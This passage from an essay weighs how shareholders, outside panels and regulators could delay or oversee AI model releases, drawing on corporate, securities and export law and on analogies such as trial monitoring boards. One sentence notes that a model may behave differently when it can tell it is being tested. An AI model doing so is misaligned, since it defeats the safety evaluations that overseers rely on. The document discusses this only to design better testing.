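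Anthropic or OpenAI could now promise a pension fund that it would not release its most capable models without the fund's consent. A narrower, more realistic promise might let the fund demand one 30-day delay if an independent reviewer reported a serious risk. This would limit the cost to the company, and the fund would not have to judge the model's safety on its own.

The new law, section 122(18), allows a company to give a veto to a stockholder who has no votes. Amazon and Google will together own 28.4% of Anthropic, all in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic could legally give either of them a veto over model releases. But Google could use it to hold back a Claude model that competed with Gemini, and antitrust officials would probably object. A pension fund has less reason to abuse a veto,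 although it might own shares in Google too.

The directors would still owe fiduciary duties when they signed such a contract, so they would need a good business reason, such as money that the company could not raise on better terms. Someone who buys listed shares from another investor brings the company no new money and has nothing to bargain with. Public shareholders could benefit from a large investor's veto, but the investor could give it up without asking them.

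### Replacing the directors

At a company without a controlling shareholder, investors can elect directors who favour more caution. In 2021, Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the oil company's 12 board seats because large funds supported its candidates. The campaign took about six months from announcement to vote. A similar campaign at Microsoft or Amazon could change how the board treats later models, but would take too long to delay one due out next month.

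New directors might also fail to delay a release, even if shareholders elected them to do so. They owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, so they cannot promise in advance to vote against a release. Three directors on a board of 12 can argue for a delay, but they don't have the votes to impose one.

A shareholder campaign to replace the board could not succeed at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX without the founders' votes. At Anthropic, public shareholders who want a different board would have to convince the trustees, who do not depend on their votes.

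### Asking a court to stop a release

A shareholder who sues over a release must overcome the business judgment rule, under which courts usually defer to directors. This requires facts that undermine that deference, such as a director's personal interest in an early release. A judge will not stop a release merely because a more careful board would have waited.

A derivative suit belongs to the company, so the shareholder must ask the board to bring it or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. That would be difficult to show at Anthropic, where most directors are independent.

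To stop a release, a shareholder would need an injunction. The court would ask whether the shareholder was likely to win, whether waiting for a full trial would cause harm that money could not repair, and whether that harm outweighed the cost of a delay. Deaths in an AI-assisted attack would be irreparable, unlike a fall in the share price, but the victims would probably not be the people suing. A judge might give the victims' interests more weight if the company were a public benefit corporation, because its directors must consider those interests.

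Delaware courts sometimes block mergers before they close. A listed company usually announces a merger weeks or months before closing and sends shareholders a long document about it, so they have time to find a fault and sue. AI developers often announce a model on the day they release it, so customers would have been using the model for weeks by the time a shareholder obtained the board's minutes.

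### Suing after something goes wrong

Shareholders have a better chance of winning a lawsuit after a disaster if the board ignored the danger. Directors' duty to oversee a company's risks is named after Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the illegal payments. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a small settlement and explained when directors could be liable, but called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

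The shareholder must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board or knowingly ignoring the warnings it produced. Directors who considered a warning and made a poor decision are not liable. Since 2023, Delaware's courts have applied the duty of oversight to senior officers too, which matters at Anthropic because officers make most release decisions.

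The most relevant case is a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A Delaware judge let the suit go ahead in 2021, partly because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and the board had no regular process for discussing it. The directors' insurers then paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

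An AI company's board can reduce the risk of a Caremark suit for failed oversight by setting up a safety committee and reading its reports, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have such committees. The threat of a suit therefore gives directors a strong reason to learn about a model's dangers but a weaker reason to delay its release.

The claim is also much stronger if the company broke the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a lawsuit against the directors of Citigroup, whose shareholders said the board had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. He held that misjudging a business risk was different from failing to notice fraud or other illegal conduct. If no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, directors could describe the release as a business risk that went badly.

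New AI laws weaken that defence. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promised outside testing before release in its framework, and its directors knowingly let executives skip the testing, a shareholder could argue that the directors had let the company break the law. Delaware's courts treat doing so knowingly as disloyalty, even if it makes the company money.

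### How many shares it takes to sue

A shareholder with even one Anthropic share can bring a Caremark suit if they owned it when the misconduct happened and keep it during the case. Two other kinds of suit at Anthropic require larger holdings.

The first would enforce the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's lawyers write in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company and certain groups of stockholders can enforce it. Sharma reports that such a group must have held at least 10% of the votes for a full year before suing and must keep holding at least that much until the case ends. The calculation excludes the trustees' shares and the founders' special share, so it is based essentially on Class A stock.

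Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after the offering, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million (Ekonomist, *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*, 2026). Amazon's 1.92 billion non-voting shares are 34% of their class (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026), so that class has about 5.6 billion shares. This leaves about 7.7 billion Class A shares, and 10% of them is 770 million.

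Anthropic's shares reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At that price, 770 million shares, more than two-thirds of the number sold in the public offering, would cost about $94 billion. Amazon's stake was worth about $235 billion but would not count, because it has no votes.

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets a much lower threshold for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, and shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it. OpenAI's investors would need the full 2% because the company is private.

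| Lawsuit | Minimum holding | Shares | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To enforce Anthropic's trust agreement | 10% of the relevant votes, for a year before suing and throughout the case | 770 million | $94 billion |
| To enforce Anthropic's duty to balance interests | 2% or $2 million, whichever is less | 16,400 | $2 million |
| On SpaceX's behalf against its directors | 3% of the company | 390 million | $53 billion |
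| On Anthropic's behalf against its directors for ignoring a critical risk | Any holding | 1 | $122 |

The Anthropic figures use the price on 3 December, and the SpaceX figures use the company's value when it went public. Texas allows a listed company to set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing derivative suits, and SpaceX planned to set it at 3%. A shareholder who met that minimum would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law.

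Many pension funds could afford the $2 million needed for a balancing suit against Anthropic, but they would struggle to win. Delaware law protects directors of a public benefit corporation if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that read an adverse report and released the model with extra safeguards would usually meet that standard.

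Investors who want faster releases can also sue under section 367. A hedge fund with $2 million in shares could claim that Anthropic's directors gave too little weight to stockholders' financial interests when they held back a profitable model. The same protection would make that suit hard to win, so directors with good reasons for a delay face little legal risk from investors on either side.

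## Outside observers and powers to halt work in other industries

Some companies have a director who needed government approval, and others need an outsider's consent for certain decisions. Arrangements like these exist at foreign-owned defence contractors, companies accused of crimes and U.S. Steel, and in clinical trials. These cases show what it takes to install an outside observer and who usually gets the power to stop work.

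### Directors the government approves

A foreign investor can own an American company that handles military secrets, but the company must first sign an agreement limiting the investor's influence. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin (2016), a security control agreement suits an investor who can put a representative on the board but does not control the company. If the investor does control it, the company may need a special security agreement, which has stricter terms. Under a proxy agreement, the owner gets no representative on the board.

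The owner's representatives share the board with outside directors whom the Pentagon's security agency has vetted. ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide from a firm that advises contractors, says these directors must be "completely disinterested" American citizens with no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner. They vote on ordinary business like any other director and also sit on a permanent government security committee, which oversees the protection of secrets.

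Outside directors owe the company the usual fiduciary duties, but they must also protect it from its owner's influence. If the owner tries to gain access to classified work, they are expected to tell the government. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, Brower and Capito (2025) warn companies that a troublesome outside director is hard to remove and may complain to the government about improper control. Such a complaint matters because the government can withdraw the company's security clearance, and with it the classified contracts.

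The federal committee that reviews foreign investments sometimes imposes a similar condition when it approves a purchase. It can require a voting security director or a nonvoting security observer. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought most of the phone company Sprint in 2013, the retired admiral Mike Mullen became Sprint's security director. The government had to approve him, even though Sprint still had public shareholders.

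A security observer typically attends board meetings, reads the directors' papers and must report suspected breaches to the government, whereas a venture fund's observer normally has to keep the same information confidential. Most of these security agreements are secret, so outsiders can rarely check how much the observers see or how often they report.

### Boeing's monitor

Prosecutors sometimes agree not to put a company on trial if it accepts an outside monitor, who checks whether the company is keeping its promises and reports to the prosecutors. Boeing's case after the two 737 MAX crashes shows how much the details of such a deal matter.

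In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government but agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. According to the department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training for pilots, and its criminal penalty was the same amount.

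Boeing's 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department did not require a monitor. Prosecutors thought the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it, so they let Boeing report on its own progress. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, they decided Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor, but a judge rejected the deal. Boeing reached a different agreement with the department in May 2025.

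| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal, which never took effect | 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | None | A monitor, for three years | A consultant, for two years |
| Who chooses | Nobody | The Justice Department; Boeing could reject one of six candidates | Boeing, with the Justice Department's approval |
| What the outsider does | Boeing reviews itself | Inspects records and sites, and interviews staff | Helps Boeing review itself and watches its tests |
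| Who gets the outsider's reports | There are none | Boeing's board and the Justice Department; the public gets a summary | The Justice Department |
| If Boeing rejects a recommendation | There are none | Boeing must propose an alternative | Boeing decides, but must give its reasons |

Under the plea deal described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing would have had 14 days to comment on the public summary, but only to point out factual errors, confidential information or personal details. An AI company could accept the same limits when commenting on a safety auditor's summary. Boeing could also have withheld its lawyers' advice from the monitor, much as a company can withhold legal advice from a board observer.

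Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected Boeing's plea deal in his *Order* (2024). He objected that the terms for selecting the monitor referred to diversity and gave the court no part in the selection, and that Boeing could ignore the monitor's advice without violating its probation. Some victims' families had wanted the monitor to report to the court because they thought the Justice Department had already failed to supervise Boeing.

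They got a weaker outside consultant instead. The new agreement, included in Boeing's *Form 8-K* (2025), gives the company the final say on every recommendation. But the consultant must promise not to work for Boeing for two years afterwards, a longer ban than California will impose on AI auditors. When O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, he wrote that the new deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe, according to Fortune (2025). But he concluded that he could not block the dismissal just because he disagreed with it. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to reconsider in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

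Neither the monitor nor the consultant could have stopped Boeing from selling an aircraft. Both agreements barred them from reviewing Boeing's design, engineering and manufacturing decisions and left that review to the FAA. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months from March 2019. A monitor at an AI company might similarly check whether staff had given testers honest information, but someone else would have to judge whether the model was safe.

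Monitors also arrive late. Boeing agreed to the consultant more than six years after the second crash. Its shareholders did not help choose either outsider, although the settlement of their lawsuit had already given Boeing a director with safety experience and an ombudsman.

### Boards that can see a trial's hidden results

A clinical trial often compares patients who take a new drug with patients who take a placebo. To keep the comparison fair, the patients, their doctors and the drug company usually do not know who is taking which. A data and safety monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the result, therefore checks that the drug is not killing people.

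The company running the trial normally appoints the monitoring board and pays its members a fee that does not depend on what they find. Before the first results come in, the company and the board agree on a charter that sets out when the board will look at the data and what would lead it to recommend stopping. A separate statistician prepares the comparison, and the board discusses it without the company present. The board then tells the company only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

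The rules for stopping a trial have to allow for chance. If a drug does nothing, a standard test at the 5% level will wrongly show an effect 5% of the time. If the board applies that test at five points during the trial, the chance of at least one false result rises to about 14%. Statisticians therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks.

Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients, half of them on a new heart drug, and the board reviews the data once, when it has results for 500 patients in each group. Under the commonly used O'Brien-Fleming rule, the board would stop the trial for success only if the death rates differed by at least 2.80 standard errors. A standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. With *n* patients in each group and an overall death rate of *p*, it is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The charter might set a lower threshold, 2.00 standard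 errors, for stopping because of harm.

| Deaths on the drug | Deaths on the placebo | Difference in death rates | Standard errors | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 60 | 4 points in the drug's favour | 2.1 | Continue |
| 40 | 70 | 6 points in the drug's favour | 3.0 | Stop, because the drug works |
| 60 | 40 | 4 points against the drug | 2.1 | Stop, because the drug may be harmful |

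A gap of 20 deaths is enough to stop the trial if the drug looks dangerous but not if it looks helpful. The lower threshold for harm causes more false alarms, but a drug that had no effect on deaths would cross it at this interim analysis only about 2% of the time. The board can also use its judgement, for instance if patients on the drug develop an unexpected illness.

These boards have stopped products that were very important to listed companies. In December 2006, the board for a large trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer ended the trial the same day and abandoned the drug. Its shares fell by about 11% on the next trading day.

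The board's decision is formally only a recommendation, but companies nearly always follow it, partly because the ethics committees that oversee trials and the Food and Drug Administration can halt a trial themselves. If the board wrongly recommends stopping a trial, the company loses its investment and patients lose a useful drug. Shareholders do not sit on these boards, and someone with a significant holding in the drug company would normally be disqualified because they could gain or lose money from the result.

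### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share gives its holder special powers over a company, no matter how much of the company the holder owns. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The government could have blocked the purchase, so both companies had a strong reason to agree to the share. According to the law firm Cravath, the share cannot be sold and carries no right to profits.

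The company needs the president's written consent to cut or delay $14 billion of promised investment, move production or jobs abroad, or close plants before agreed dates, Holland and Alper report. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* notes that the full security agreement is not public. Under later presidents, the powers will pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to AP's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*.

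The golden share had an effect within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the chief executive that Trump would use the share to block the plan. The company dropped it, apparently because of that threat.

The share also lets the government appoint one independent director, according to S&P Global. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) appoints David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, for as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. Shapiro may therefore be independent of U.S. Steel but not of the president. Trump also let William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, exercise some of the share's powers for him.

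If the government makes U.S. Steel keep an unprofitable plant open, Nippon Steel bears the loss. A shareholder who loses nothing by vetoing decisions may do so too often, as critics of Anthropic's trust also argue. A president who held such a share in an AI company could also delay a model for political reasons, or refuse to delay a dangerous one.

U.S. Steel is a Delaware corporation whose charter gives the president powers of consent, so it is a working example of the charter veto that Anthropic could give its trust. The trust's Class T stock already resembles a golden share, but it carries no veto.

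### A design for model releases

| Arrangement | Who grants the power | What triggers it | Who pays for a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-approved director or observer | The government, as a condition of a clearance or a foreign purchase | A suspected breach of the security agreement | The company |
| Corporate monitor | Prosecutors or a court, after alleged misconduct | Nothing, because a monitor can recommend changes but not halt work | The company |
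| Clinical trial board | The company running the trial, through a charter | A limit fixed in advance, or the board's judgement | The company, and patients who needed the drug |
| Golden share | The company, under pressure from the government | A plan to do something on an agreed list | The company's other owners |

Ordinary shareholders have none of these powers, although they bear much of the cost when an outsider makes a mistake. The government got its powers by threatening to withhold something the company needed, such as a clearance or permission for a sale, and public shareholders cannot do the same.

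The clinical trial board is the best model for deciding on a release. It acts before the product goes on general sale, its members understand the evidence, and the company cannot change the limit after seeing a bad result. An AI company could appoint a similar panel of outside experts for each major model. The company and the panel would have to agree on the tests and the limit before the company had results. They would also have to finish the tests before anyone set a launch date, because a company that has already promised customers a date will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

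For example, the panel might require strong evidence that a model's safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. If testers made 300 independent attempts and none succeeded, the panel could be 95% confident of this. It might therefore delay the model if even one attempt succeeded. But a model whose safeguards fail in 0.1% of attempts would still have a 26% chance of failing this test, so the panel would delay many acceptable models.

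A larger test would reduce both kinds of mistake. If the testers made 1,000 attempts and the panel allowed up to four successes, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about 0.4% of the time. In the earlier example, holding back a model cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion over three months, or roughly $560 million a month. If failing the test meant a one-month delay, the expected cost of wrongly delaying the safer model would fall from about $145 million to about $2 million. The extra 700 attempts would almost certainly cost much less than this saving.

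The panel would also need a rule about repeated tests. An unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each test by luck has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts if the company makes only superficial changes between them. The panel could demand a stricter result after each failure, as a trial board demands stronger evidence when it checks results early and often.

AI tests are a poorer guide than a count of deaths. Real attackers may find methods the testers did not try, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. A company could reduce these problems by releasing the model to a small group of customers first and letting the panel review any incidents before a wider release. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos to selected partners could have worked this way. But a staged release would not make sense for a model that could do severe harm in the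 hands of one customer.

An American AI company could also ignore its panel more easily than a drug company can ignore a trial board, because no federal regulator approves models before release. To fix this, the company's charter could require the panel's consent above the agreed limit, as U.S. Steel's charter requires the U.S. president's. A weaker version would let the directors overrule the panel by a recorded vote but require the panel to report the decision to a public authority, as a security observer must.

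Shareholders could campaign for such a panel and ask the company to publish its charter, including any limits whose disclosure would not help attackers. They should not expect seats on it, because a pension fund with a large stake would have the same conflict of interest that keeps investors off the boards that monitor drug trials.

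## Legal limits on giving safety information to some investors

A listed company could break securities law by showing a safety audit to just one pension fund, even if both had good intentions. It would have to consider what other shareholders knew, whether the fund might trade, and whether the fund was foreign. The audit might also contain secrets that the company could not lawfully show to any investor.

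### Telling one shareholder before the rest

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), an SEC rule from 2000, bars companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* lists the recipients it covers, including brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and any shareholder likely to trade on the information. If a company deliberately gives one of them material non-public information, it must publish the information at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within a day.

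In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors at a private meeting that its third-quarter revenue had risen 45% from the previous quarter, CNA reported. It could do this because it was not yet a public company. Now that it is public, it could not give a few funds such a figure without telling everyone. OpenAI is still private and can brief its investors as it likes.

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade. A routine test that found nothing new would not usually be material, but a failed test that delayed a major model almost certainly would be, because the company would lose sales. Many findings fall between these two cases, and a cautious lawyer will advise the company not to disclose them.

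When the SEC adopted Regulation FD, it said that selective disclosure had much the same economic effects as insider trading. It also worried that managers would use information to win favour with particular analysts. An AI company could do the same with safety briefings by inviting friendly funds and leaving out those that had criticised it. The rule therefore protects some of the shareholders who care most about safety, even though it makes private briefings harder.

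Regulation FD does not stop a company from talking to people who are not investors. It does not cover ordinary business communications with customers, suppliers and government agencies, according to FindLaw's *New Regulation FD Prohibits Selective Disclosure* (2000). Anthropic can therefore report a failed test to a regulator without publishing it, and can show its internal systems to METR's evaluators because they are not acting as investors.

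A company can also share safety information with an investor who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. A spoken agreement is enough, though a written one is easier to prove. According to PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100*, the SEC's staff say the investor does not also have to promise not to trade. But an investor who agrees to confidentiality then has to comply with insider trading law.

### A fund that knows too much to trade

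American insider trading law forbids buying or selling shares on the basis of material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. Under an SEC rule, agreeing to keep information confidential creates such a duty, but the courts have not fully settled whether such an agreement also creates a duty not to trade.

In 2004 the chief executive of Mamma.com, an internet search company, told the investor Mark Cuban about a planned share sale that would probably lower the share price. Cuban sold his 600,000 shares before the announcement and avoided a loss of about $750,000. The SEC sued him. A judge dismissed the case in 2009 because Cuban had agreed at most to keep the news confidential, not to refrain from trading. An appeals court revived it, and in 2013 a jury cleared him. A company that gives a fund a safety report should therefore include a trading ban in its agreement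 with the fund.

The ban would be a particular problem for index funds, because they trade whenever clients add or withdraw money or the index changes. Suppose a pension fund has $40 billion in a portfolio that copies the American stock market, and 2% of it, or $800 million, is in Anthropic. On 1 March, Anthropic tells the fund in confidence that its next model has failed a safety test and will be three months late. The company plans to announce the delay on 31 March.

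| What happens in March | What the fund would normally do | What it does under the ban | Effect on the fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fund expects the shares to fall 10% | Consider selling | Keeps all its shares | Loses $80 million if it is right |
| It needs $500 million to pay pensions | Sell a little of everything, including $10 million of Anthropic | Sells only other shares | Loses an extra $1 million if Anthropic falls 10% |
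| The index raises Anthropic's weight from 2% to 3% | Buy another $400 million of Anthropic | Buys none | Misses a $40 million gain if Anthropic rises 10% on other news |

The first loss is no worse than an ordinary index fund's, since an index fund would also have kept the shares. But the pension fund's trustees may have to explain to members why they knew about the delay and did nothing. The $40 million gain is only 0.1% of the portfolio, but missing it would still be a poor result for a fund that is supposed to match the index. If Anthropic's shares fell instead, the fund would benefit from not having bought them, which is legal because it made no trade.

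The fund could separate the people who talk to companies from the people who trade. SEC rules give an institution a defence if the person who decided on a trade did not know the information and the institution had reasonable procedures to keep it from them. Large asset managers already have such procedures. At a small pension fund, the same few people may do both jobs, and they must not pass the information to an outside manager who trades for the fund.

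The agreement could also set a date by which the company must publish the information. Lenders often insist on such a date when they negotiate with a troubled borrower, so that they can resume trading its debt. In the example, the fund would have 30 days to urge the directors to take the failed test seriously, but it could not warn other shareholders or explain publicly why it was worried.

A longer gap between company reports could lengthen these bans. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). The law firm SRFC says companies might then hold more unpublished information and need to bar insiders from trading for longer. Funds would have more reason to decline safety briefings that came without a date for publishing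 the information.

### When a large fund presses too hard

The way shareholders ask for safety information can also affect what they must disclose to the SEC. An investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report the holding to the SEC. A passive investor can use a short form, Schedule 13G. An investor that holds the shares with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company must instead file Schedule 13D, explain its plans, and update the form within two business days of a material change.

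Asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own more than 5% of many companies, so preparing and updating the long form for each would be very expensive. A manager that switches from the short form to the long form because its purpose has changed also cannot vote its shares or buy more until ten days after filing. Even a short ban could make an index fund miss its target.

For years, the SEC's staff took the view that investors could generally discuss social and other public-interest issues without losing the right to use the short-form Schedule 13G. The staff withdrew that view on 11 February 2025, according to JD Supra's *Making Sure Newly Cautious Shareholders Get the Information They Want*. BCLP's *Shareholder engagement by investors may trigger requirement to convert* (2025) notes that a fund can still explain how its opinions affect its votes. But a fund may lose the right to use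 Schedule 13G if it presses managers to adopt a specific measure. The law firm Dorsey gives the staff's example of a shareholder that states or implies it will vote against directors unless the company changes its policy.

An investor can lose the right to file the short-form Schedule 13G by making certain demands, regardless of their tone. These include calls to sell the company, restructure it or elect directors other than the company's own candidates, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Passive/Aggressive Investor*.

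BlackRock could probably tell Microsoft safely that it generally votes against directors who ignore serious AI risks. It would be much riskier to say that it would oppose the chairman unless Microsoft commissioned a safety audit by June. A demand to delay a particular model would also be a request for a specific measure, so BlackRock could raise its concerns but would have to be careful about adding a threat.

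BlackRock and Vanguard suspended meetings with companies after SEC staff changed their guidance. BlackRock resumed on 24 February and Vanguard in early March, according to *Both Vanguard and BlackRock Resume Engagements Following Corp Fin Guidance* (2025). Some of the effect seems to have lasted. Debevoise's *SEC Provides Additional Clarification Around Schedule 13G Eligibility for Shareholder Engagements* (2026) mentions reports that large index managers took fewer meetings and became less willing to give their views. In September 2026 the staff added an answer about meetings that the company requests. They last updated their answers on ownership reports on 17 November, so a fund should check the current text before a difficult meeting.

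Few investors will ever reach the 5 per cent threshold at Anthropic, which is about 385 million Class A shares and would have cost $47 billion at the price on 3 December. New York City's pension funds can press the company as hard as they like and stay far below the threshold. But at Microsoft or Amazon, a campaign cannot win without the votes of the largest asset managers, which have the most to lose by joining it openly.

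### When investors become a group

Smaller funds can cross the 5% threshold together, because the law adds up the holdings of investors who act as a group in buying, holding, voting or selling shares. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research organisation, market participants understood before 2023 that a group required an agreement, such as a promise to vote the same way. In October that year, the SEC (2023) said in guidance that an express agreement is not always necessary, but that shareholders do not form a group merely by exchanging views, meeting managers together or jointly filing an advisory proposal.

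Suppose six pension funds each own 1% of Microsoft. They could sign a joint letter asking for an independent safety audit, much as investors in mining companies asked for information about dams. If they agreed to vote together against the chairman until they got the audit, they would probably count as a group owning 6% and have to file Schedule 13D, the long disclosure form.

Each fund could instead decide on its own and announce how it would vote. The funds would lose some bargaining power, because none could promise Microsoft the other five funds' votes in return for an audit.

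### Sovereign funds and other foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. The Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) extended these reviews to some non-controlling investments in companies with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. An AI developer could qualify because of its technology or its users' data.

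There is no minimum stake for such a review. It depends on what the investor gets with the shares, under the definition reproduced by FindLaw. The conditions closely match the powers that safety-minded shareholders might want:

| What a shareholder might want | What can bring a foreign investor under review |
| --- | --- |
| A detailed safety audit | Access to non-public technical information |
| A board observer | A board or observer seat, or the right to nominate someone for a board seat |
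| A say over releases | A part in substantive decisions, other than by voting shares |

An earlier version of the rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, referred to decisions on the "use, development, acquisition, or release of critical technology". A contractual right to delay an advanced model could easily fall under this wording, though it was probably not written with chatbot launches in mind.

MGX, a sovereign investor from Abu Dhabi, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. A report explaining how a Claude model broke into banking software would be useful to him in both roles, so American officials might object to MGX reading it.

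MGX could also come under review if it bought ordinary shares now and Anthropic gave it an observer seat later, because a change in an investor's rights can count as a new transaction. Investors from some allied countries, such as Canada and Britain, can qualify for an exemption from the rules on small stakes. For other investors, a review could take longer than the decision they wanted to influence. In 2025 the committee cleared 66% of the short filings it received, down from 78% the year before, and asked for a full filing in 26% of cases, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*.

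Investors who do not report a deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can face government action years later. The committee opened 62 inquiries into unreported deals in 2025, and that July the president ordered a buyer to undo a 2020 acquisition, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*.

A sovereign fund can usually avoid review by staying passive. It can still vote its shares for a safety audit, because the rules do not treat ordinary voting as grounds for review. An official example in the eCFR shows that it can also invest through a fund whose American manager makes all the decisions, provided the sovereign fund gets no technical information, no board or observer seat, and no say in the company's decisions.

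In an example from FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information*, a company tells its foreign investor that it has finished a prototype but leaves out the technical details. This does not count as access to technical information. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably tell MGX that an auditor had completed a cyber review and found no serious problem, though MGX would not be able to judge whether the review was any good.

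### Trade secrets, export controls and classified tests

An audit may describe training methods or weaknesses that a rival would like to know. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that sent such an audit to thousands of shareholders could lose that protection. Even a confidentiality agreement with an investment fund may not reassure the company if the fund also owns shares in its competitors.

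A safety audit given to a public pension fund could become public, because state laws often give citizens access to the fund's records. In 2003 the venture firm Sequoia Capital excluded the University of California from its future funds after the university had to publish its investment returns. Many states have since exempted some confidential investment records from disclosure. An AI company could also let a fund's expert read the audit at the company's offices without taking a copy, but the expert would have less time to check it and could not easily ask a colleague for help.

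Since 2016, federal trade secret law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. An auditor could use this protection to report suspected fraud, but not to tell shareholders that a lawful release was unwise.

Under export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The department lifted the controls within weeks, but Anthropic warned investors that something similar could happen.

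If the government put similar controls on a model's technical details, an Indian citizen working for a New York pension fund on a temporary visa might need a licence to read them. The fund could give the job to an American colleague. Export rules generally do not cover published information, so anyone could read a summary the company was free to publish, but the summary would have to leave out most of what made the details sensitive.

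Classified information is harder to share than a trade secret because the company cannot decide to release it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether Claude reveals dangerous nuclear information. If government testers classify a finding, only people with a security clearance and a need to know can read it. Investors do not get a clearance by owning shares, and most directors do not have one either.

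A company that expected classified findings could put one or two directors with security clearances on its safety committee, as some defence contractors do. These directors could read the findings and, in wording the government had approved, advise the other directors to wait. The others would have to trust that advice without seeing the evidence. The company might also avoid the problem by not asking for government tests, because submitting a new model for review was still voluntary in July 2026, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*.

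### How to share a failed test

Suppose an independent auditor finds a way to make a new model help with cyberattacks, and the company delays the release by a month. The company could tell its shareholders in several ways.

| Method | What investors learn | Main legal advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published summary | All of them learn that the model failed and how serious the problem was | Nobody has an unfair advantage or has to stop trading | It leaves out the method of attack, so investors cannot check the conclusion |
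| Full report to a board committee | Nothing, unless the company publishes something | The details stay inside the company | Shareholders have to trust the directors |
| Confidential report to one fund, with a trading ban | The fund gets some or all of the details | It satisfies Regulation FD | The fund cannot trade or warn others, and a foreign fund may face a review |
| Auditor's conclusion to one fund | The fund learns only that the model failed | It protects trade secrets and technical details | The fund still has to keep the news confidential and stop trading |

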